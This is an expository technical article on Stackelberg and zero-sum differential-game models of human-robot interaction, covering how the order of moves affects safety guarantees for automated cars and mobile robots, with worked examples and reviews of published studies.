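# Stackelberg-game models of human-robot interaction and what the order of moves means for safety

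## Leaders, followers and what a safety guarantee says

A Stackelberg game models two decision-makers, a leader who acts first and a follower who sees that action before choosing its own. Economists devised it to study competing firms. Roboticists now use it for robots, often automated cars, that share space with people. Some derive safety guarantees from it, which are proofs that the robot and the person will not collide as long as the person behaves in certain ways.

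In a merge, an automated car comes down a ramp towards a lane where a human driver is approaching, and one of them has to go first. *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, by Inala, Ma and colleagues, includes a merge among its test tasks, and its notation is typical. The *state* $x$ consists of each vehicle's position (two coordinates), speed and heading, which makes eight numbers in total. At each time step the robot takes an *action* $u_R$ and the human an action $u_H$. Each action here is a steering angle and an acceleration within fixed limits. A function $f$, the dynamics, gives the next state: $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_{R,t}, u_{H,t})$. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *safe region* $X_{\text{safe}}$ contains the states in which the two vehicles are at least some fixed distance apart.

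The model represents what each driver wants as an *objective*, a score that the driver tries to maximize. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) compute the car's score by adding up rewards over time, which can reflect progress, comfort, fuel and courtesy as well as safety. Safety can therefore appear both as a boundary that the state must not cross and as one item in a score, where enough progress might outweigh it. Inala and colleagues rule out this trade-off for the human by setting the human's reward for an unsafe state to minus infinity.

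### The order of moves

Write $R_R(x, u_R, u_H)$ for the robot's score and $R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$ for the human's. If the robot leads, the human's best response to a robot action is

$$BR(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H),$$

and the robot chooses its own action with that response already in the calculation:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x, u_R, BR(u_R)).$$

The robot's choice and the human's reply to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives the same definition, but with costs to minimise instead of scores to maximise. When both sides choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's action, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

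Some invented payoffs make the difference visible. In each cell the robot's score comes before the human's.

| | Human brakes | Human keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges ahead | 3, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Robot waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A robot that leads can predict that the human will brake if it merges (1 beats −100) and keep speed if it waits (3 beats 0). Merging is worth 3 to the robot and waiting is worth 1, so it merges. If the human leads, the same table gives the opposite result: the human keeps speed and the robot waits. Under simultaneous play, both outcomes are Nash equilibria and the table doesn't determine which one occurs, so the human and the robot will crash if each aims for the equilibrium it prefers.

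Real controllers show the effect too. In *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Hang and colleagues solved one simulated highway merge as both a Nash game and a Stackelberg game. As Stackelberg leader, the automated car took longer to decide than under Nash play, but it merged faster and into a larger gap. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kataria, Yan and Liu tested both kinds of controller on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. With Nash controllers and a symmetric start, both cars gave way and stayed where they were. With one car as leader and the other as follower, the follower gave way and the leader went.

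Heinrich von Stackelberg published the idea in 1934 as a variant of Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which two firms choose their output simultaneously. Suppose the price starts 12 above the cost of producing a unit and falls by one for every unit sold. By the formulas in Salas's *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), Cournot's firms then make 4 units each and earn 16 each. Stackelberg's leader, who knows how the other firm will react, makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. Control theorists took up the model in the 1970s. *Stackelburg solution for two-person games with biased information patterns* (Chen and Cruz, 1972) extended it from a single decision to games that unfold over time, and Simaan and Cruz followed in 1973. Basar and Olsder (1980) describe the leader as the more powerful player, able to enforce a strategy on the other.

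### When the follower is indifferent

The definition assumes a single best response, but several responses may serve the follower equally well. An optimistic leader assumes that the follower will pick whichever of these is best for the leader, while a pessimistic leader assumes it will pick the most harmful one. In a merge where the human is indifferent between easing off and holding speed, an optimistic robot assumes the human will ease off. If the human holds speed and a collision follows, the human's behavior was still consistent with the model.

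Salas gives a small example in which the choice between optimism and pessimism determines whether the problem has a solution. The leader picks a number $x$ to minimize $|x| + y$, and the follower then picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. The follower chooses $y = 0$ when $x$ is negative and $y = 1$ when $x$ is positive, and every $y$ is equally good when $x = 0$. An optimistic leader picks $x = 0$, expecting $y = 0$ and a total of 0. A pessimistic leader expects a total of 1 at $x = 0$ and does better with a slightly negative $x$. Choosing $x = -0.01$ gives 0.01 and $x = -0.001$ gives 0.001, and the pessimist has no best choice because a negative $x$ closer to 0 is always better.

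Optimistic models assume that a follower who is indifferent between responses will choose the one that suits the leader. The standard defence is that the leader can often give up a little payoff to make the follower strictly prefer that response. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that in generic games, meaning for a dense set of payoff tables, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff even if the follower does not break ties in its favour.

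This defence is weaker for safety than it looks. The leader may have to randomise to induce the good response, and the theorem concerns average payoffs, so it does not rule out a collision on a particular run. The leader must also know where the tie lies. If Salas's follower switches at $x = -0.05$, a leader who stops at $-0.01$ gets the bad response and incurs a loss of 1.01. A robot near a tie faces the same problem whenever its estimate of the human's objective is slightly off.

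Many modellers avoid the problem of ties by assuming that the follower has a unique best response. *Stackelberg Strategic Guidance for Heterogeneous Robots Collaboration* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption in planning for two robot arms. Kataria and colleagues adopt the optimistic rule in their text, but their printed algorithm keeps the first follower action that reaches the lowest cost, so the order in which the program lists the actions decides a tie.

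### Opposed aims and partly shared aims

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A robot that treats the merge as zero-sum plans as if the human wanted a crash. If each of the human's payoffs in the table is the negative of the robot's, the human responds to a merge by keeping speed, so the robot waits. In a general-sum game, the two sides' aims may partly agree, as they do in the original table, where both lose 100 in a collision.

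*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the drawbacks of zero-sum and general-sum models. A safety monitor based on a zero-sum game protects the robot against any control the human might execute, but it intervenes so often that the robot makes little progress. A general-sum model lets the robot rely on the human's interest in avoiding a crash, but if that model is wrong, the safety guarantee fails. The payoff a robot can guarantee itself against an opponent, its maximin or minimax value, also depends on who moves first.

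### Committing once or choosing again

A merge takes several seconds, so "the leader's action" could mean the next tenth of a second or the whole manoeuvre. In open-loop play, an agent commits to a complete sequence of actions at the start. In feedback play, it chooses again at each step after seeing the state. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, traces the distinction to the information the players have.

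The difference between open-loop and feedback plans doesn't matter to someone who controls a fully predictable system alone, because a plan that is best at the outset remains best halfway through. Chen and Cruz observed that in games the two can lead to different solutions. For example, an open-loop robot commits to its plan, so its threat to accelerate into the gap whatever happens may induce the human to brake. If the human fails to brake, stopping becomes the better option for the robot, and a feedback robot would stop. A human who foresees this has less reason to give way.

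Fisac and colleagues consider open-loop models of the human follower hardly realistic except over very short horizons, because the human would have to observe or exactly predict the car's future trajectory and then treat it as fixed. They report that this assumption can make the car undesirably aggressive. Their own planner uses feedback play over a longer horizon of ten half-second steps, working backwards from the last. For each state, it computes the human's likely response to each car action, then the car's best action, then the state's value to both the human and the car, and carries those values to the preceding step. Because the computation grows quickly with the number of states and actions, they run it on a simplified model of the two cars and leave the next half-second to an open-loop planner with more detailed physics.

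Many controllers fall between open-loop and feedback control. The one that Kataria and colleagues tested predicts 1.5 seconds ahead, assuming that each car will hold a constant acceleration. Each plan is open-loop, but the car still responds to new observations because the controller recalculates a hundred times a second.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee in this field has the same logical skeleton. Let $A$ be the set of human policies that satisfy the stated assumptions and $X_0$ the set of permitted starting states. The robot's policy is safe if

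$$\text{for all } \pi_H \in A \text{ and all } x_0 \in X_0: \quad x_t \in X_{\text{safe}} \text{ at every time } t.$$

Inala and colleagues define their version, "safe modulo fault", in this way. They assume, roughly, that the human avoids an accident when able to, allows for the possibility that the robot will take a certain cautious action, and has some evasive action available, such as braking.

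The strength of such a statement depends almost entirely on $A$. If $A$ contains every policy the human could physically carry out, the result is a worst-case guarantee, and the robot is usually very cautious. If $A$ contains only policies that always brake for the robot, the proof is easy but covers few drivers. The theorem does not cover behavior outside $A$, so if $A$ excludes drivers who never look up, a collision with one does not refute it. Inala and colleagues assume that the human always avoids an accident, but they acknowledge that real drivers' accidents contradict this. They suggest two explanations: the driver failed to take an available safe action, or the other car did something the driver had not anticipated.

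The guarantee also depends on the initial states $X_0$, since no policy can save a robot that is already about to hit a wall. Inala and colleagues start from states in which the cautious actions of both sides keep the system where it is. In the driving example, this means both vehicles are at rest. The dynamics $f$ must also describe the real vehicles, because a proof about a car that stops in 30 metres does not carry over to the same car on ice.

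### Why the robot usually leads

Inala and colleagues assume that the robot acts first, but this is easy to miss because they state it in the description of the system, before their numbered assumptions about the human. The choice is common, partly because planners that predict other cars' paths and then treat those cars as moving obstacles can become so cautious that the robot hardly moves, which engineers call the "frozen robot" problem. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, contrast a car that merges behind such an "obstacle" with one that anticipates the human's braking and merges ahead. They start from the premise that the car's actions affect what other drivers do, whether or not its planner accounts for this. Fisac and colleagues make the car the leader because, in their model, the human can choose each action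 based on what the car is doing at that moment.

None of this shows that the human is a follower. Chen and Cruz thought the Stackelberg strategy reasonable when one player knows both cost functions and the other knows only its own, but an automated car has at best an estimate of what the human wants. It also cannot make a driver brake who refuses to. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) points out that the classical equilibrium assumes the leader knows the follower's best response, which in practice it may not. The paper also proves, surprisingly, that a leader that corrects a mistaken belief partway through a game can do better overall than if it had been right from the start. Salas suggests that there may be no game and that the leader may just be solving an optimisation problem that includes a model of someone else, which is probably the most honest reading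 of the mathematics.

Other modellers assign the roles differently. In *Signal Prediction for Loss Mitigation in Tactile Internet* (2025), the human leads and the robot adapts. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), either party can lead or follow, so both may lead or both may follow.

Data from human drivers support the looser view. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) uses data from 990 merges by nine pairs of people in a driving simulator. Neither driver had right of way, and they could communicate only through the motion of their cars. In one pair, the left driver usually braked and the right driver barely reacted, but in one trial the left driver held speed for about a second and then accelerated, and the right driver braked. Twenty-eight of the trials ended in a collision.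 The setting was artificial, with a view from above and no steering, and both drivers were human. Still, it is hard to identify a fixed leader in the data, and Siebinga and colleagues argue that drivers influence each other in both directions, while many automated controllers assume that only the human responds.

In the controller that Kataria and colleagues tested, leadership is a binary input that someone sets beforehand. A leader still gave way to a car travelling at constant speed once the predicted collision penalty was high enough. But when they set both cars to lead, the cars collided. They report that in simulation one car yielded in the same conflict, but the smallest distance they give between the two cars' centres is 2.3 centimetres, which is hard to reconcile with a safe crossing. When they set both cars to follow, both stopped.

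## How the order of moves changes a worst-case guarantee

A person and a robot approach each other in a corridor, and each chooses the left or right side, as marked on a plan of the building. If the robot chooses $u_R$ and the person chooses $u_H$, the *margin* $m(u_R, u_H)$ is +1 when the sides differ and they pass safely, and −1 when the sides are the same and they collide.

Suppose the person is hostile and wants a collision. If the person moves second, the robot cannot avoid one, because the person can always choose the same side. If the robot moves second, it takes the free side and passes safely, even though the available actions and the person's intentions are the same.

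A robot that moves first is safe if the person also wants to avoid a collision, notices the robot in time, and has room to move, because the person can then see which side the robot has taken and take the other. If both choose at the same moment, they can collide even when both are trying to avoid it.

| | Hostile person | Person who wants to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person moves second | always a collision | safe |
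| Robot moves second | safe | safe |
| Both move at once | collision possible | collision possible |

Choosing its move by coin toss helps the robot only if the person cannot see the result before moving. Against a hostile person who has to guess, the toss avoids half of the collisions, which is still far from a guarantee of safety.

### Max-min and min-max

If the robot moves first against a hostile person, the best margin it can guarantee is $\max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} m(u_R, u_H)$, or max-min. If the person moves first, the robot can guarantee $\min_{u_H} \max_{u_R} m(u_R, u_H)$, or min-max. In the corridor, max-min is −1 and min-max is +1.

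Max-min can never exceed min-max, in the corridor or in any other game. For any pair of actions $u_R$ and $u_H$,

$$\min_{u_H'} m(u_R, u_H') \;\le\; m(u_R, u_H) \;\le\; \max_{u_R'} m(u_R', u_H).$$

The left end does not depend on $u_H$ and the right end does not depend on $u_R$. The inequality between the two ends therefore still holds if we pick the $u_R$ that makes the left end largest and the $u_H$ that makes the right end smallest, which gives

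$$\max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} m \;\le\; \min_{u_H} \max_{u_R} m.$$

A robot that can guarantee safety when it moves first can therefore also guarantee it when it moves second. The corridor example shows that the reverse does not always hold, so a proof that assumes the robot responds to the person does not guarantee safety if the person responds to the robot instead.

Many papers use costs instead of margins, which swaps the names "upper value" and "lower value". With a cost $J = -m$, the robot minimises and the hostile person maximises. The robot-first game then has the *upper value*, $\min_{u_R} \max_{u_H} J = +1$, and the human-first game has the *lower value*, $\max_{u_H} \min_{u_R} J = -1$. Hochart (2019), in *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games*, defines the two by which player may adapt to the other. In the lower game, it is the player who minimises. A robot that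 has to move first therefore faces the upper value if it minimises a cost and the lower value if it maximises a margin, and both names occur in the robotics literature for the same cautious robot.

### The continuous-time version

People and robots in a corridor adjust their paths continuously instead of taking turns. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, handle this by giving the adversary a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that sets the adversary's movement based on the robot's movements up to and including the present instant. Although the adversary cannot use the robot's future movements, knowing the current one gives it a small but permanent advantage.

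The follower is the player whose action can depend on the other's, wherever that player appears in the formula. In the formal definition, the adversary picks a rule before the robot picks its movements, but the adversary is still the follower because the rule can make their action depend on the robot's. For example, a hostile person who adopts the rule "copy whatever the robot does" wins in the corridor, however early they adopt it.

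Bansal and colleagues add that the adversary need not be reacting to anything. One of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the robot's chosen control, and it could occur by chance. A person reading a phone might drift into the robot's path in the same way a hostile person would move into it, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover both.

To compute the guarantee, let $\ell(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, for example the distance between the two bodies minus the distance at which they touch. Let $V(x, \tau)$ be the smallest margin that will occur between time $\tau$ and the end of the period at time 0, if the robot plays as well as possible and the human as badly as possible. Tian and colleagues obtain it from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality,

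$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + H(x, \tau, \nabla V),\; \ell(x) - V(x, \tau) \right\} = 0, \qquad V(x, 0) = \ell(x),$$

where the *Hamiltonian* $H$ is

$$H(x, \tau, \nabla V) = \max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} \nabla V^{\top} f(x, u_H, u_R).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points towards safer states, so $\nabla V^{\top} f$ is the rate at which the motion $f$ makes the state safer. The robot maximizes this rate, and the human, choosing second, minimizes it. A computer starts from the final time, where $V$ equals the margin, and works backwards in small steps. The term $\ell(x) - V$ keeps $V$ from rising above the present margin, because moving apart later does not undo a collision that has already happened.

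The *unsafe set*, or backward reachable tube, consists of the states where $V(x, \tau) \le 0$. From these states, the robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision before time 0. Where $V$ is positive, the controller can keep the system a strictly positive distance from failure throughout (*Estimation-Aware Reachability*, 2026). The robot may then use any control until it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, where it must switch to the control that attains the maximum in $H$.

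For the corridor, let $y$ be the sideways offset between the centres of the person and the robot, and suppose they touch if the offset is 0.6 metres or less when they pass. The robot can sidestep at speed $r$ and the person at speed $h$. If we ignore the walls and let $p$ be the slope of $V$ with respect to $y$, the robot's best choice adds $r|p|$ to the Hamiltonian and the person's worst choice subtracts $h|p|$, so the sideways part is $(r - h)|p|$. When the robot makes its best choice and the person makes the worst one, the offset therefore grows by $r - h$ metres each second, or shrinks if the person is faster.

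If the robot sidesteps at 0.5 metres per second and the person at 0.3, the sideways offset between them grows by 0.2 metres every second. A robot that starts directly in front of the person is then safe if the two are more than three seconds apart. If both are equally fast, the offset stays the same, so the robot is safe only if the offset already exceeds 0.6 metres. If the person sidesteps at 0.8 metres per second, every offset up to 1.8 metres is unsafe when the two are four seconds apart.

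Few problems are this easy to solve by hand. The usual software computes $V$ on a grid of states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The merging cars in the previous section have eight state variables, so a grid with 100 points for each variable would have $10^{16}$ states.

### Isaacs' condition

The Hamiltonian puts the robot's choice before the human's. Isaacs' condition, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, says that this makes no difference:

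$$\max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} p^{\top} f(x, u_H, u_R) = \min_{u_H} \max_{u_R} p^{\top} f(x, u_H, u_R) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } p.$$

*A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025) notes that authors often assume Isaacs' condition, $\max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} p^{\top} f = \min_{u_H} \max_{u_R} p^{\top} f$, to show that a zero-sum differential game has a single value. The condition holds whenever the two controls enter the dynamics separately, as $f = g(x, u_R) + k(x, u_H)$. Both sides then equal $\max_{u_R} p^{\top} g + \min_{u_H} p^{\top} k$, since neither player's choice affects the other's term. Two bodies that each steer themselves, such as two cars or the person and the robot in the continuous corridor, have dynamics of this kind.

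The margin in the one-shot corridor does not split in this way, because with left as −1 and right as +1 it is the product $-u_R u_H$. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) contains a similar case, with a running cost of $|\alpha - \beta|^2$ and both controls between −1 and 1. If the player who chooses $\alpha$ to minimise the cost has to go first, the best choice is 0, and the cost is 1 per unit of time because the opponent picks −1 or 1. If that player can see $\beta$, copying it makes the cost zero.

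Even when Isaacs' condition holds, the worst-case guarantee depends on who commits to a whole trajectory in advance. In the continuous corridor, suppose the person and the robot both start in the centre, two seconds apart, and can sidestep at 0.5 metres per second. If the person must announce a full path first, the robot can end up at least a metre away and pass safely. If the robot must announce its path first, the person can meet it at the end. If both adjust from instant to instant, a hostile person can force a collision regardless of which of them sees the other's current movement.

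In *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994), Victor tries to keep a point inside a strip while Ursula tries to push it out, and his influence fades over time as hers grows. For every strategy of Ursula's that varies continuously with the state, there is some position at half-time from which the point can stay inside forever. Victor is strong enough early on to steer it there, but the right position depends on what Ursula will do later. He can win from some starting points if he knows her whole strategy in advance, but no starting point guarantees him a win if he knows only her past and present moves.

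In viability theory, the study of sets that a controlled system can remain inside, the two orders of moves correspond to two kinds of set. Let $\nu$ be a direction pointing out of a set at its edge, $v$ Victor's control and $u$ Ursula's. In a *discriminating domain*, Victor can respond to each of Ursula's actions with one that stops the state from leaving: $\sup_u \inf_v f^{\top}\nu \le 0$. A *leadership domain* requires a single action of Victor's that works against all of hers: $\inf_v \sup_u f^{\top}\nu \le 0$. The second condition is at least as strict, because a max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max, and the two coincide under Isaacs' condition.

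The order of moves still makes a small difference at the boundary. *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) assumes Isaacs' condition and compares what two players, Ursula and Victor, can guarantee when one sees the other's control. If Victor sees Ursula's control, he can keep the state inside a discriminating domain forever. If she sees his instead, he can still keep the state within any chosen distance of the domain, however small, for any finite time. A robot in Victor's position can compensate by slightly increasing the distance that counts as a collision.

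Published theorems have also been wrong about the boundary. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that the usual reading of $V \le 0$ as "unsafe" needs the further condition that, for each robot action, the velocities the adversary can produce form a convex set, one without gaps. Their counterexample is equivalent to a corridor where the person can sidestep only at full speed, left or right, and a collision requires an offset of exactly zero. At zero offset the equation gives $V = 0$, yet the robot can escape. It stands still until the person's steps have produced some offset, then moves at full speed in the direction that increases it, and the person can at best cancel that movement. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about this immediately, and in their example the theorem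 errs towards caution by classifying a safe state as unsafe.

### Planning for the upper value

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, with a journal version in 2026, propose a faster approximation for robots that cannot afford the full computation. Their robot commits to a sequence of actions $u^{0:T}$ and assumes that the human will respond with the most harmful sequence $w^{0:T}$. It seeks the sequence that attains the upper value,

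$$\overline{V}(x) = \inf_{u^{0:T}} \sup_{w^{0:T}} J(x, u^{0:T}, w^{0:T}).$$

Christie and Losey attribute the gap between the upper and lower values to a failure of Isaacs' condition, which they apply to whole action sequences. Such a gap can exist even when the condition holds at every instant, as in the corridor.

Their method first approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic. Solving this simplified game with standard matrix equations gives a starting sequence for each side. Two nested random searches then refine these sequences using the original dynamics and cost. The inner search makes $N$ random changes to the human's sequence and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. The outer search, repeated $M$ times, changes the robot's sequence and keeps changes that lower that cost. Both occasionally accept a change for the worse, which helps them escape solutions that are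 only locally best. The robot repeats the search at every time step.

The algorithm as printed can end with an unsafe plan, as the corridor example shows. Suppose a collision costs 10, a safe pass costs 0, and the robot can also wait in a doorway at a cost of 1. The upper value is 1, and the robot should wait. But the outer search scores each new robot plan against the human sequence found for the previous plan. If both are on the left, moving right appears to cost 0 because the human is still on the left, so the search chooses it over waiting. The inner search then moves the human to the right, and the robot moves back. Because the robot's plan changes last, the search can end with a plan that appears to cost 0 but has a worst-case cost of 10.

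Christie and Losey acknowledge that a search of finite length may not find the best plan. Separately, the cost function in their driving task assigns a finite penalty to being in the same place as the human, so even the best plan could include a collision if it allowed enough progress. The method plans cautiously but does not guarantee that no collision will occur.

They compared their method with two linear-quadratic approximations and, where possible, an exact solution, averaging over 100 simulations per task. In a task with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, all the methods reached similar costs. In simulated driving, and with two seven-jointed arms sharing a workspace, their method achieved lower costs than the two approximations. It was also the fastest. The exact method took more than an hour on the driving task, and they could not run it on the arms, whose state has 26 dimensions.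 The simulated humans pursued their own goals with some noise, so the comparison measures performance among ordinary people more than in the worst case.

They also ran a study with 24 people, who walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with ILQ, the better of the two approximations. The new method produced significantly fewer "collisions", defined as the drone coming within half a metre of the person. It also produced slightly more circuits of the room, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Participants rated the new method safer and more attentive, and the difference in predictability fell just short of significance (p = 0.073).

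The collision statistics appear to contain a reporting error. Christie and Losey report F(2, 86) = 4.16 with p < 0.001, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.02. Their figures would be consistent if 4.16 were a t value. The difference is significant at the 5% level either way.

### The robot that cannot move

Once the corridor has walls again, a robot that keeps to one side can retreat only so far, and an equally agile person with enough time can always step into its path. Stopping doesn't help, because a hostile person can walk into a parked robot. The only safe choice is the doorway, so a robot that plans for the worst case waits there whenever anyone is about, even for people who would gladly have stepped aside. Worst-case planning is therefore another cause of the "frozen robot" problem, which also affects planners that treat other cars as moving obstacles.

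How badly a robot freezes depends partly on whether the analysis assumes it can respond to the person's movements. Forward reachability computes everywhere the person could be and looks for a path that avoids all of it. A person who is four seconds away and sidesteps at 0.5 metres per second could be anywhere across a two-metre corridor, so no such path exists. Backward reachability, the method behind the unsafe set, is usually less restrictive because it assumes the robot can dodge later. Tian and colleagues note that backward reachability still often marks safe states as unsafe.

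Christie and Losey let the designer choose how much of the worst case to consider by setting a number $\lambda$, which limits how far the human's sequence may stray from a predicted one. In simulations with one to ten people, a smaller $\lambda$ shortened routes but led to more collisions when people departed from the prediction. In a further 1,089 trials, they varied how the robot modeled the human and whether the human actually ignored, avoided or followed it. Collisions were generally rarest when the model was right. A robot that expected to be followed kept its distance more often and took longer to reach its goal.

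Other methods shrink the unsafe set with a model of the human that the robot checks during the interaction, or assume that the human will take some evasive action when necessary. Both kinds let the robot leave the doorway by ruling out some of the things a person could do.

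## Planning around a human who is expected to respond

A robot can rule out some of the things a person could do by assuming that the person will do whatever is best for them, given what the robot is about to do. Sadigh and colleagues built a planner for automated cars on this assumption in 2016. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* why the planner does not solve the full game, in which neither side knows what the other wants. That game takes too long to compute and may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. People also don't seem to solve games when they drive. The planner therefore treats the human as a follower whose response the car can calculate.

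### From driving data to a plan

Before the car plans anything, its designers estimate what human drivers want. They record a person driving in a simulator and write the driver's score $R_H$ as a weighted sum of features, which favour speed and penalise collisions. The weights $w$ come from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to a score that would explain it. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver is noisily optimal,

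$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) \propto \exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)\big),$$

so better actions are more likely but none is certain. They look for the weights that best explain the recorded driving, and the car then applies the same weights to everyone it meets.

On the road, the car considers a plan $u_R$ for the next few time steps, starting from state $x_0$. It then makes the leader's calculation from the first section, with short sequences of actions in place of single ones:

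$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

The designers learn the weights by assuming that the driver usually chooses the best action, with some noise, but the car ignores that noise when it plans and assumes the driver will always choose the best action. The car then carries out only the first step of its plan, observes the new state and plans again.

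To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how the car's score changes when the plan changes slightly. Part of that change is direct, and part of it comes through the human's response:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The last factor is awkward because $u_H^*$ is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh uses the fact that the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero at the human's best response, and stays zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition with respect to $u_R$ gives

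$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}.$$

The computer can compute both second derivatives from the formula for $R_H$. L-BFGS, a standard hill-climbing method, then uses the gradient to improve the plan in close to real time. The resulting plan is better than similar plans, but it may not be the best overall.

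An invented example shows how the influence term, which accounts for the robot's effect on the human's response, changes a plan. Let $r$ be how sharply the robot cuts in and $b$ how hard the human brakes, so $r - b$ is the remaining tightness. The human dislikes both braking and tightness, with $R_H = -b^2 - (r-b)^2$. The robot is rewarded for cutting in sharply and penalized for tightness, with $R_R = 2r - (r-b)^2$. The human's best response is $b = r/2$, whose slope of one half matches the formula above.

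| How the robot plans | $r$ | Robot's score if the human responds | Robot's score if the human does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the human will not brake | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Predicts the braking but ignores its own influence on it | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Leads, with the influence term | 4 | 4 | −8 |

The middle row is the Nash equilibrium. The leader cuts in twice as sharply because it knows that each extra unit of $r$ will produce another half unit of braking.

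The formula also assumes that nothing limits the human's choice. If the human in the example can't brake harder than 1, their response stops growing once $r$ reaches 2, but the formula still gives a slope of one half. A robot that relied on the formula would cut in more sharply on a driver who was already braking as hard as possible.

### Influencing drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner by adding a term to the car's score that rewarded a particular effect on the human. When they subtracted the square of the human's speed to slow the human down, the car moved in from the next lane so that the human would have to brake. When they rewarded the human's position towards the left or right, the car blocked two lanes so that the human would move into the third. To get the human to go first at an intersection, the car backed up slightly. The optimisation produced these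 manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

Ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience, then drove against the car in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. In the control condition, the car's score resembled the one learned from humans, with no added term. The participants' squared speed was significantly lower when the car was programmed to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They moved left or right as intended (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and significantly more of them went first at the intersection (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). Sadigh notes that real drivers moved in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly.

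This is good evidence that the car can influence people in a simulator. It is weaker evidence about drivers in general, because the large degrees of freedom come from repeated measurements on the same ten people. The outcomes were speed, position and order of crossing, so the results don't show whether influencing drivers this way is safe.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the planner is also more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. It describes the moving-obstacle approach as "physically safe" but defensive and hard for others to interpret.

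### Letting the human react as the manoeuvre unfolds

In Sadigh's model, the human responds to the whole plan at the start. Fisac and colleagues replaced this with the five-second feedback game described in the first section, in which the human chooses again at every step. They reduced the eight state variables to three: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the automated car's sideways position. A second version adds the human's sideways position. The resulting grids have about 74,000 and 227,000 points, few enough for a computer to solve the game in advance and store the answer as a table.

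The car still uses a planner like Sadigh's for the next half second, but its score now includes the stored value $V_R$ of the state where the short plan ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{M} r_R(x_t, u_{R,t}, u_{H,t}) + V_R\big(g(x_M)\big),$$

where $r_R$ is the reward at each step, $M$ is the number of steps and $g$ converts the full state to the simplified one. A half-second plan can therefore take account of what is likely to happen over the next few seconds.

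They compared the two planners on a simulated highway with a simulated human driver. In a merge where the car started behind the human, the half-second planner overtook but never moved into the human's lane, while the combined planner did both. In an overtaking test, the half-second planner accelerated, braked and stayed behind, while the combined planner got past. The version that allowed the human to change lanes tailgated first, because the model predicted that this would make the human move over. It went around only if the human stayed in the lane.

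To test whether the improvement came only from looking further ahead, Fisac and colleagues extended the open-loop planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different trajectories. The car still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 metres per second, the car had to brake abruptly because its planner predicted at every step that the human would speed up out of its way.

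Fisac and colleagues normally left out the influence term. Their planner improves the car's plan while holding the human's predicted path fixed, then updates that path and repeats, as in the middle row of the table. When they restored the term, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. They attribute this to the assumption that the human will make way in advance. That may not be the whole explanation, since their simulated driver had an accurate forecast of the car's next half second, the full length of the short plan. The car crashed even though the feedback game, the better long-range model, was still guiding it.

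### What the leader gains and takes for granted

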